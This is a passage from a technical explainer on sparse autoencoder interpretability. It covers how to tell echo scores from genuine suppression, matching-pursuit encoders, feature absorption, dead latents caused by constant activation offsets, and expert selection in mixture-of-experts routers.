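Latent 2 outputs zero, but its score is positive and its margin is −1.2, so the simple rule classifies it as suppressed. If we delete latent 1 from the ranking, latent 2 outputs 1.8, which also suggests suppression. Both tests are wrong, because the 1.8 comes from the first concept rather than from latent 2's own concept.

A better test is to subtract the winner's contribution from the input and encode what remains. Subtracting $3d_1$ leaves nothing, so latent 2 scores 0. If the input had been $x = 3d_1 + 2d_2$, latent 2 would have scored 3.8 before the subtraction and 2 after it, which is the true amount of the second concept.

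A researcher doesn't know the true amount of $d_1$, though. On the mixed input, latent 1 scores 4.2, of which 1.2 comes from the second concept. Subtracting $4.2d_1$ leaves latent 2 with a score of 3.8 − 4.2 × 0.6 = 1.28.

| Input | Latent 2's score | With latent 1 deleted | After subtracting $3d_1$ | After subtracting latent 1's full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3d_1$ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $3d_1 + 2d_2$ | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2 | 1.28 |

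The 1.28 is too low but still leads to the right conclusion. For an input $c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2$ with overlap $\rho$, subtracting the winner's full score leaves latent 2 with a score of $c_2(1 - \rho^2)$, which doesn't depend on $c_1$ and is zero exactly when the second concept is absent.

In a real SAE the encoder's weights usually differ from the decoder's directions. Subtracting an amount $c$ of $d_1$ changes latent 2's score to

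$$\pi_2' = \pi_2 - c\,(w_2 \cdot d_1),$$

where $w_2$ is latent 2's row of encoder weights. The test therefore needs one multiplication and no second run. If the encoder has a bias, the result should be compared with the score that the bias alone would give. An encoder can also learn weights that cancel an echo in advance, so that $w_2 \cdot d_1$ is close to zero or negative.

When several latents are active, subtracting each one's output can remove too much. If $k = 2$ and $x = 3d_1$, both latents are active and the reconstruction is $3d_1 + 1.8d_2$, which overshoots the input. Fitting both amounts together and subtracting the results avoids this, because the fitted amounts are 3 and 0. The second latent is active even though its fitted amount is 0, so an active latent can also be an echo.

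Spare places may have a similar effect during training. Bal trained top-k SAEs on artificial data in which about 1.6 of 32 features were active at a time. With $k = 4$, each of the 22 features the model represented well had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. With $k = 13$, only 11% did, although the reconstruction was far more accurate. If some of the lowest-ranked active latents in Huang and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 128$ also fill spare places, their dropping out under paraphrase wouldn't mean that the SAE had stopped representing a concept.

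Overlaps in large dictionaries are usually much smaller than 0.6, but they add up. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time and typical strengths of 4 to 5. The average overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour was about 0.15, so an active neighbour alone could add about 0.7 to an absent feature's score. Random directions in 768 dimensions overlap by only about 0.036, but 34 active features would together typically move an absent feature's score up or down by about 0.9, so a score has to be well above 0.9 to count as evidence that the feature is present.

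The subtraction test fails when the winner's concept isn't in the input. Suppose the input contains two concepts with orthogonal directions, $x = d_1 + d_2$, and a third latent's direction lies exactly halfway between them. The third latent scores 1.41 and the others score 1 each. Subtracting the winner's contribution removes the whole input, so both concepts now appear absent. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether the third latent represents a genuine combination of the two concepts or has won by accident.

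### Autoencoders that subtract as they go

Some SAEs build the subtraction into the encoder. They use *matching pursuit*, an older method for describing a signal as a sum of a few patterns. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the procedure. The encoder starts with a residual $r$ equal to the input minus a bias, then repeats three steps:

1. Score every latent by the overlap between its direction and $r$.
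2. Select the latent with the highest score and record that score as its activation.
3. Subtract the score times the latent's direction from $r$.

On the input $3d_1$, the first round subtracts the whole input, so latent 2 never receives a positive score. On $3d_1 + 2d_2$, latent 1 scores 4.2 in the first round and latent 2 scores 1.28 in the next. Latents still compete in each round, but overlap with an earlier winner no longer helps a latent win. A silent latent's score on the final residual is therefore a better guide to whether its concept is absent than its score on the original input. If the final score is still clearly positive, the encoder may have used all its rounds before it could select that latent.

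Costa and colleagues point out that encoding in a single pass is guaranteed to find the right latents only when their directions barely overlap. They trained several kinds of SAE on handwritten digits, and the matching-pursuit version reconstructed them best for a given number of active latents. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions than those of the other SAEs, but the latents it selected for any one image overlapped less. Matching pursuit should reduce this overlap because it subtracts each selected latent's contribution before choosing the next, so a latent similar to one already selected has little left to match.

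A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested the method on 20 artificial concepts arranged as parents and children. At low and moderate overlap, only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between parents and children and the overlaps among concepts on the same level. At high overlap, it began to fail too. The matching-pursuit SAE also reconstructed the activations of four image models more accurately than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cautions that the procedure chooses the best latent at each step without looking ahead and may be less suited to concepts without a hierarchy.

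Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents correspond to real concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could check this because they knew the true features in their artificial data. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but partly by fitting the noise from overlapping features without learning the features themselves. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes this test more demanding than the one with 20 concepts and probably closer to a language model.

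A dictionary that is too small also weakens the subtraction test, because concepts without their own latent stay in the residual and produce echoes there, however carefully we subtract the winners. A score that falls to about zero after subtraction is still good evidence that the original score was an echo, provided that the winner's concept was in the input. A score that stays positive is weaker evidence that the latent's own concept is present, because it may be an echo of a concept the dictionary lacks.

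*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) describes another way to correct the scores. It treats an ordinary top-k encoder as one step of an iterative procedure and adds learned refinement rounds, keeping at most $k$ latents after each. A later round can drop a latent that was selected because of an echo, whereas matching pursuit never removes a latent it has selected. The number of rounds also no longer depends on $k$. Refinement still can't recover very weak concepts, because an active latent has to be strong enough to stand out from noise and interference from other features.

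## Feature absorption, where suppression is learned into the encoder

A latent can score zero or below even though its concept is present, because the encoder has learned to switch it off on certain inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. It is the opposite error to an echo, which gives a latent a positive score for a concept that isn't in the input.

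The main example comes from an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It activates on most of them but not on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. Latent 1085 activates instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

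### Why one latent is cheaper than two

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for everything else about the word "short". These are orthogonal unit vectors. The word "sand" gives the input $f_1$, and "short" gives $f_1 + f_2$. $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues analyse an SAE with one general and one specific latent. The degree of absorption, $\delta$, ranges from 0 to 1.

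| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On "short" the general latent outputs $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent outputs 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error doesn't discourage absorption. Many SAEs also have an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of all activations. On "short" that sum is $2 - \delta$, so full absorption halves it. If 5% of inputs contain both concepts and 20% contain only the general one, full absorption lowers the average sum from 0.30 to 0.25, so training pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

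The proof assumes the specific latent's decoder direction can grow longer without a penalty. If the direction must have length 1, the specific latent has to output 1.41 under full absorption, which still incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two outputs of 1. A top-k SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another concept. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small BatchTopK SAE.

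They also trained an SAE on artificial data with four orthogonal concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, it learned one latent for each. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first concept's latent did not activate on inputs that contained both.

Full absorption works best when the strengths of the two concepts keep a fixed ratio wherever they occur together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models absorption this way, whereas Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE while letting the general concept's strength vary.

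| General concept | Specific concept | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this *partial absorption*. The specific latent supplies a fixed 0.78 of the general concept, and the general latent supplies the difference. In the last row the difference is −0.03, which makes the general latent's score slightly negative, so it outputs zero even though three quarters of the usual amount of its concept is present.

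Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different arrangement, in which one shared latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose an input contains $k$ specific concepts, each made of a shared direction and a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $\lambda k$. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

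$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

The formula describes a specific concept that has no latent at all. It doesn't cover "short", because with $k = 1$ the shared latent never gives a lower loss. In 12 of 16 settings, top-k SAEs trained on artificial data switched to the shared latent about where the formula predicts.

### What the score and the knock-out show

The next table applies the earlier tests to the two-latent SAE under full absorption. The word "lamp" contains neither concept.

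| Input | General latent's score | With the specific latent deleted | After subtracting the specific latent's contribution | Amount of $f_1$ in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "lamp" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three tests give the same results for "short" as for "lamp", so they wrongly indicate absence. The score can also be clearly negative, such as −0.5 for the input $f_1 + 1.5 f_2$.

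Deleting the specific latent leaves the general latent's score at 0, so the general latent stays inactive even in a top-k SAE, where the deletion lowers the cutoff for activating.

Subtracting the specific latent's contribution exposes echoes, but it fails here because that contribution is now $f_1 + f_2$. The subtraction therefore removes the evidence for the general concept along with the rest of the word. Subtracting $f_2$ alone would restore the general latent's score to 1, but the SAE has no latent whose decoder direction is $f_2$.

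We also can't determine from the SAE's weights whether the zero is a mistake. If "short" were a separate concept whose direction merely overlapped with that of "starts with S", a good encoder would cancel the activation caused by the overlap, and its weights would be exactly the same as those of the absorbed SAE. To call the zero a mistake, we need to know from outside the SAE that "short" is an instance of "starts with S".

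If we know both directions, we can split the general latent's score on "short" into +1 from $f_1$ and −1 from $f_2$. This is the same combination of excitation and inhibition that silenced neuron B. Absorption is therefore suppression under the definition used here, even though no rival suppresses the latent when the SAE runs.

These calculations describe the toy model. For latent 6510, Chanin and colleagues report the output on "short" but not the score. Its SAE uses JumpReLU, so the score may have been positive but below the threshold.

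### Finding absorbed concepts with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, using labelled examples of a concept. It doesn't depend on the SAE, so it can provide an independent check on a silent latent. Chanin and colleagues used first letters as their concepts because the correct label is never in doubt. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They measured absorption in five steps:

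1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word in question.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for that letter. An extra latent counts if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines *precision*, the share of detections that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases detected.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
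4. Estimate how much deleting each active latent would lower the model's preference for the correct letter over the others.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. The second step prevents harmless splits from counting as absorption. For example, one SAE had separate latents for lower-case and capital L, and either could be inactive when the other was active.

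Chanin and colleagues applied this to the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, including some top-k SAEs on Llama. They found absorption in every SAE they tested. They plot the rates but don't give an overall figure. Absorption was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents. Rates varied widely between letters and had no obvious pattern across layers.

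Width probably has this effect because a wider SAE has room for more latents devoted to single words. Huang and colleagues found the opposite effect of sparsity under paraphrase, with rare latents dropping out more often at larger $k$. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that no choice of $k$ removes both problems. In Gemma Scope, allowing more active latents also raised the first-letter latents' recall but lowered their precision, and no SAE's best latent matched the probe.

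The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words whose main latent is still weakly active, and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so deleting latents at the original word has little effect.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

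A probe can detect information that the model never uses. If that were happening here, the disagreement between the probe and latent 6510 would be weak evidence about how the model represents first letters.

Chanin and colleagues respond with a deletion test. In their example, deleting latent 1085 on "short" changed the model's preference for S by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and found that deleting what was left had no significant effect, so the model answers using the same part of the latent that the probe detects.

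This is a strong reply for words that meet the test's conditions, because for each of them there is evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent. But the prompt asks for the first letter, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text, where the model has less need of that letter. First letters are also an unusually easy case. With a concept such as deception, the labels may be doubtful, and a probe could learn something that only tends to accompany the concept.

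Later measures gave up some of this evidence in order to cover more cases. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, changed the measure after manual inspection turned up absorption that the original had missed. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the new version measures each latent's contribution to the probe's direction instead of deleting latents, which makes it more consistent across layers. An appendix by Chanin and colleagues describes this kind of measure. The share of the concept that latent $l$ supplies is

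$$\frac{z_l\,(d_l \cdot p)}{x \cdot p},$$

where $z_l$ is its output, $d_l$ its decoder direction, $p$ the probe's direction and $x$ the model's activations. In the second row of the partial-absorption table, the specific latent supplies 78% of the general concept and the general latent 22%. The original measure would ignore this case because the general latent is still active.

The objection to probes applies more strongly to these measures, because a contribution to the probe's direction doesn't show that the model uses it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports partial and full absorption separately for GPT-2 and covers families of related concepts as well as first letters. It counts absorption as full only if the main latents are essentially zero and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the concept.

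### Training the general latent to stay active

The best-known remedy is the *Matryoshka* SAE, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested on artificial data with known general and specific concepts. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent was zero whenever one of its specific concepts appeared, but this did not happen in the Matryoshka SAE.

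The two-latent SAE shows why. Suppose the smallest group contains the general latent but not the specific one. On "short" it can reconstruct only $(1 - \delta) f_1$, so its error is $1 + \delta^2$. Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) is discouraged because it raises this error from 1 to 2. With an L1 penalty, a little absorption would still lower the total loss, because the penalty falls in proportion to $\delta$ while the error rises only in proportion to $\delta^2$. The smallest group also doesn't discourage absorption if it contains both latents.

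*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead replaces random tokens in the training text with a fixed string, to break up patterns of co-occurring concepts. This addresses the right cause, since the benefit of absorption is proportional to how often the two concepts occur together. The method seems less suited to "short", because masking the word removes both concepts.

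*C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages consistent activations across samples. In its SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a condition from its theory held for 88.1% of the latent pairs involved in absorption, and most exceptions had very little absorption.

None of this solves absorption in general. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared current methods on visual data and found that both full and partial absorption still systematically damaged the concept hierarchies.

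### Tests on data with known concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data includes the condition that produces absorption. About two thirds of its concepts belong to 128 trees, and a concept in a tree can occur only if its parent also occurs.

The Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, which detected their closest matching concepts with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common concepts had an average F1 of 0.974 and a recall of 0.968, so the activations contained enough information to detect nearly every occurrence. When reliable labels are available, a well-trained probe is therefore a good way to check whether a concept is present when its latent outputs zero.

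The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 can't be attributed to absorption alone, because the SAEs' small dictionaries also encourage latents to mix several concepts, and F1 counts false alarms as well as misses. To isolate absorption, a researcher could select inputs that contain a general concept but for which its latent outputs zero, then check how much of the general concept's direction the specific latents supply. The result might not transfer to a language model, because the benchmark assumes that every concept is a single direction.

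The same kind of data can test the measures themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of SAEBench's measures, partly by comparing them with known concepts. Two could get worse as an SAE trained longer, and most were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. He left out the absorption measure because it assesses one specific fault rather than overall quality. Its reliability therefore remains less certain, and a small difference in absorption between two training methods is weak evidence unless it recurs across several training runs.

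## Latents that never fire on any input

Researchers call a latent *dead* if it outputs zero on every input in a dataset. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of their latents were dead when they took no precautions to prevent it.

Many latents are dead before training begins, when their weights are random and they have no concept to detect. So we can't conclude from a dead latent alone that a concept never occurs in the data.

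A negative score or stronger rivals can keep a latent at zero on a whole dataset, just as on a single input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call a latent *dead-by-ReLU* if its score is never positive, and *dead-by-TopK* if its score is sometimes positive but never ranks in the top $k$. They wanted to explain why, with identical SAE settings, almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2 but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

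### A constant part and a varying part

In layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activations have large, nearly constant values on every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In a new SAE with random weights and no biases, the large dimension adds about 10 to a latent's score on every input if its weight is 0.01, and subtracts about 10 if its weight is −0.01. If the latent's weight vector has length 1, the other dimensions typically change the score by only about 1, so a latent with the positive weight always has a positive score, and one with the negative weight never does.

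More generally, let $\mu$ be the average activation and $w_i$ the encoder weights of latent $i$. The score splits into

$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term, the *shift*, is the same on every input. The second, the *signal*, depends on the input. Simon and colleagues compare their sizes using

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension.

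With random weights of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the shifts are roughly normally distributed across latents, with standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Each latent's signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ across inputs. The shifts are therefore $\gamma$ times as spread out as the signals, whatever the number of dimensions.

Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, which is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. A latent whose shift is further below zero than this never gets a positive score, so

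$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In the top-k competition, a latent has to exceed the cutoff instead of zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the $k$ latents with the largest shifts win on almost every input, which keeps the cutoff nearly constant. It lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations of the shift above zero, where $n$ is the number of latents. The share that never gets through is therefore

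$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $\gamma = 15$, $k = 64$ and $n = 8192$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284 and $t_k$ is 2.42. By the formulas, about 39% of latents never have a positive score and about 98% never reach the cutoff. The second group includes the first, so about 60% of latents are silent only because of their rivals.

| $\gamma$ | Score never positive | Never in the top 64 | Sometimes positive, always outranked |
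|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.1% | 74.4% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 97.0% | 67.3% |
| 15 | 38.8% | 98.4% | 59.5% |
| Very large | 50.0% | 99.2% | 49.2% |

For AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15, and Simon and colleagues report that about 98% of latents are dead at the start (99.0% in another of their tables). The prediction is very close to the reported total, but this comparison covers only the total, not the split between the two causes.

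The normal distribution is symmetric, so if 39% of latents never have a positive score, another 39% have a positive score on every input. Only 1.6% of all latents ever win, which leaves about 37% that always have a positive score and always lose. Their weights are random and their scores are positive because of the shift, but the simple rule would count them as having evidence for their concepts on all 100,000 inputs.

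The knock-out fails in the same way, since removing all the rivals would switch these latents on for every input. Attribution from a baseline of zero would assign most of the score to the constant part. Using the average activation as the baseline avoids this, because the score is then assigned only to the signal.

### Testing the explanation

Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and the initial death rates in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation with $\gamma$ was 0.82 for the dead-by-ReLU rate and 0.89 for the dead-by-TopK rate. These correlations are strong for a quantity with no fitted parameters, but they show only that layers with a higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead latents, not that the predicted percentages are right.

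The result also depends on rescaling every token's activations to the same size before computing $\gamma$. In the image model DINOv3-7B, the correlation across layers was −0.61 without this step. The rescaling is justified because, when there are no biases, multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change which of its scores are highest.

Artificial data gives better evidence of cause and effect. Simon and colleagues generated activations from 100 known features, five active at a time, and added a constant to one dimension. Death rates rose steadily with the constant, and the observed dead-by-ReLU rates closely matched the formula. When they kept the average fixed and changed the spread, death rates had the same relationship with $\gamma$.

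The most direct test is *mean-centring*, which removes the offset by subtracting the average activation before encoding. In untrained SAEs, it lowered the share of dead latents from 83% to near zero on ESM3, a protein language model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. This is strong evidence that the offset caused most of these latents to be dead.

The formula is less accurate for ESM3. $\gamma$ is about 8 on the layer that Simon and colleagues used for most of their ESM3 tests, so the formula predicts that 97% of latents are dead. If their 83% refers to that layer, the prediction is too high. They found that signals in some ESM3 layers occasionally take extreme values, the largest about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so a few unusual inputs activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

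The SAE's bias can do the subtraction if it is initialized to the average. The choice of average matters because a few tokens with huge activations can distort the ordinary mean. On one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the ordinary mean raised the share of dead latents from 55.1% to 89.0%. Centring on the geometric median, which extreme tokens affect much less, reduced it to zero.

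### Why outranked latents recover first

An SAE can also learn the offset during training, but this helps the two kinds of dead latent at different speeds. Neither kind receives a gradient from the reconstruction error, so other parameters have to change first. An outranked latent can recover when its rivals' scores fall, but one whose score is always negative can recover only after the bias absorbs the average activation.

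On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, the outranked latents recovered within about 200,000 training steps, even when Simon and colleagues froze the bias. The latents with negative scores recovered much more slowly, and didn't recover at all when the bias was frozen. The bias learns slowly partly because its gradient, unlike those of the encoder weights, doesn't grow with the size of the inputs. The active latents therefore learn to reconstruct the average first, which leaves little error for the bias to correct.

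The absolute size of the offset therefore affects how many dead latents recover during training, although only the ratio $\gamma$ affects how many are dead at the start. AlphaFold3 and one ESM3 layer both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but the average activation is 160 times larger in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

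*AuxK*, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced, gives some dead latents a gradient. It takes the error left by the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct it as $\hat{e}$. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The dead latents compete only with one another for these places, so one with a score of 4 can receive a gradient even if the usual cutoff is 5. One with a score of −2 can't, because the ReLU blocks it.

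The shared bias may offer a way around this. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out that the auxiliary gradient also reaches the bias, and changing the bias can change every latent's later score. However, Simon and colleagues found that AuxK did not noticeably speed up the bias's learning.

AuxK didn't make the outranked latents recover much faster in their experiments either. It mainly helped by stopping more latents' scores from falling below zero. When the winners' scores fall, some other latents' scores fall too and become permanently negative. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancelled about half of the recoveries without AuxK and almost none with it. At $\gamma = 30$, they cancelled nearly all the recoveries in both cases.

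An older remedy for outranked units is to lower the cutoff early in training. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes units that are selected early and keep being reinforced while the others never learn. It recommends starting with a large $k$, such as 100, and reducing it to 15 over the first half of training. This gives more units a chance to be selected, but it doesn't help a latent whose score is always negative. Simon and colleagues warn that reducing $k$ during training can itself kill latents.

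Training a latent whose score is negative requires a loss that acts before the ReLU. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which provides a gradient whenever a latent is inactive. Anthropic's researchers found the penalty extremely helpful, but they present their results as preliminary and give no comparison without it. They also set each latent's encoder bias so that all latents fire at the same rate at the start, which compensates for differences in the shift.

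*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a simpler penalty for a relative of the SAE, adding a multiple of $-\sum_i \pi_i$ to the loss. This pushes every score upward equally, whether positive or negative. Neither penalty depends on whether the latent's direction would improve the reconstruction, so a latent that starts firing doesn't necessarily represent a concept.

### Deaths that remain after centring

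Centring can leave many outranked latents when most of the variation in the activations lies along a few directions. Suppose one latent's score varies between −10 and 10, and another's follows the same pattern between −2 and 2. The weaker latent is positive on half the inputs, but the stronger one scores higher on all of those. If enough latents follow the stronger pattern, the weaker one never fires.

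The table shows this for untrained SAEs on four of the models that Simon and colleagues tested. *Effective rank* measures how many directions carry the variation, given here as a percentage of all dimensions. *Whitening* rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally.

| Model | Effective rank | Dead at the start | After centring | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |
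| AlphaFold3 | 8.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.4% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |

In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variation. Before centring, 17% of latents never had a positive score and 79% were outranked by rivals. Centring eliminated the first group, and the remaining dead latents were all outranked. About 58% of latents were still dead after training. Whitening fixes this but also changes what the SAE learns, because errors in directions that used to vary little now count as much as errors in the others.

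Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, propose starting the latents in the directions in which the data varies most, without changing the data itself. Combined with an optimiser that skips inactive latents, this reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with about a million latents for attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B. Simon and colleagues found the method much less useful for Evo1, where it worked only if every latent started in the same one or two directions.

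Wang and colleagues leave open whether low effective rank causes the dead latents in their data, and their results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. With $k = 32$ and 32,768 latents, 45.7% of latents were dead at one layer of Llama's main stream of activations and 0.26% at another, although the effective ranks were almost identical (3,611 and 3,634). They subtracted the average activation before computing effective rank, so a difference in that average could explain the gap without affecting their measure.

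### Whether the data contains the concept

Simon and colleagues also checked whether SAEs with many dead latents were missing concepts that the data contained. They counted how many of 187 biological concepts had a latent in an ESM3 SAE that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7. With 8,192 latents and the same data, centring raised the count from 73 to 127. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents found 100. The missing concepts were therefore present in the activations, but the uncentred SAE had failed to learn them.

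Revived latents don't necessarily represent the missing concepts. In the largest SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained, AuxK left fewer dead latents than their own starting method, but its reconstruction was worse. They conclude that the revived latents contributed little.

A latent can also look dead because its concept is rare. If a concept appears on average once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents counted as dead in some of their SAEs still fired occasionally, although they suspect the cause was poor training rather than rare concepts.

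With a larger sample, a working latent for a rare concept would eventually fire, but few of the latents silenced by a large offset would. At $\gamma = 15$, increasing the sample from 100,000 to a million inputs lowers the predicted share of latents with no positive score only from 38.8% to 37.6%.

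## Unselected experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts and the layer runs only those the router selects, so an unselected expert never processes the input. Its score shows how the router ranked it, not what the expert would have output. An SAE computes each latent's score from that latent's own weights, so even a latent that loses the competition has responded to the input.

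### How a router selects experts

In an ordinary language model, each layer passes every token through a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ such networks and uses $k$ of them per token. If $x$ is the list of activations for the token, the router computes a logit for each expert, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs of the selected ones:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot x, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}.$$

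Here $w_i$ holds the router's weights for expert $i$, $E_i(x)$ is the expert's output, and $S$ is the set of $k$ experts with the highest logits. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts per layer and selects 8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 and selects 4.

The sign of a logit has no meaning here, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the selection nor the weights. The simple form of the knock-out is also uninformative, because any expert will run if we remove enough rivals, and a feed-forward network outputs something other than zero on practically any token. We therefore learn nothing about the token when a silent expert becomes active.

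The router's probabilities are not much better as a measure of evidence. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained language models with about a billion parameters, 27 experts per mixture-of-experts layer and $k = 2$. With a softmax over all the experts, the 25 unselected ones received 66% of the probability on average. With sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give exact zeros, they received 15%. The two models predicted text almost equally well, so the probability on the unselected experts depends heavily on the formula that produces it.

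### Silence that has little to do with the token

Without a corrective, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained. Most models therefore add a balancing loss during training. A common version, which comes from an early model called the Switch Transformer, is

$$\lambda N \sum_i f_i\, \bar{p}_i,$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all the selections in a batch, $\bar{p}_i$ is its average probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength. On each token, the gradient lowers the logits of experts that are busier than average, weighted by the token's own probabilities. It does so even if a busy expert is the best one for that token.

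Lasy and colleagues argue that small batches strengthen this effect. A single document is mostly about one subject, so spreading its tokens evenly over the experts splits up that subject. The argument is less convincing for OLMoE-1B-7B, one of their two test models, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens. But some training programs compute the balancing loss on smaller pieces of the batch, as Brogueira and colleagues did, and the argument would then apply.

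DeepSeek-V3 balances its experts by adjusting a bias for each one according to its recent load. An expert can therefore miss the cutoff on a token because it received many tokens in earlier batches. Removing the biases and ranking the experts again would show whether they kept the expert from being selected. The effect of a balancing loss can't be removed this way because it is in the router's weights, much as absorption is in an SAE's encoder.

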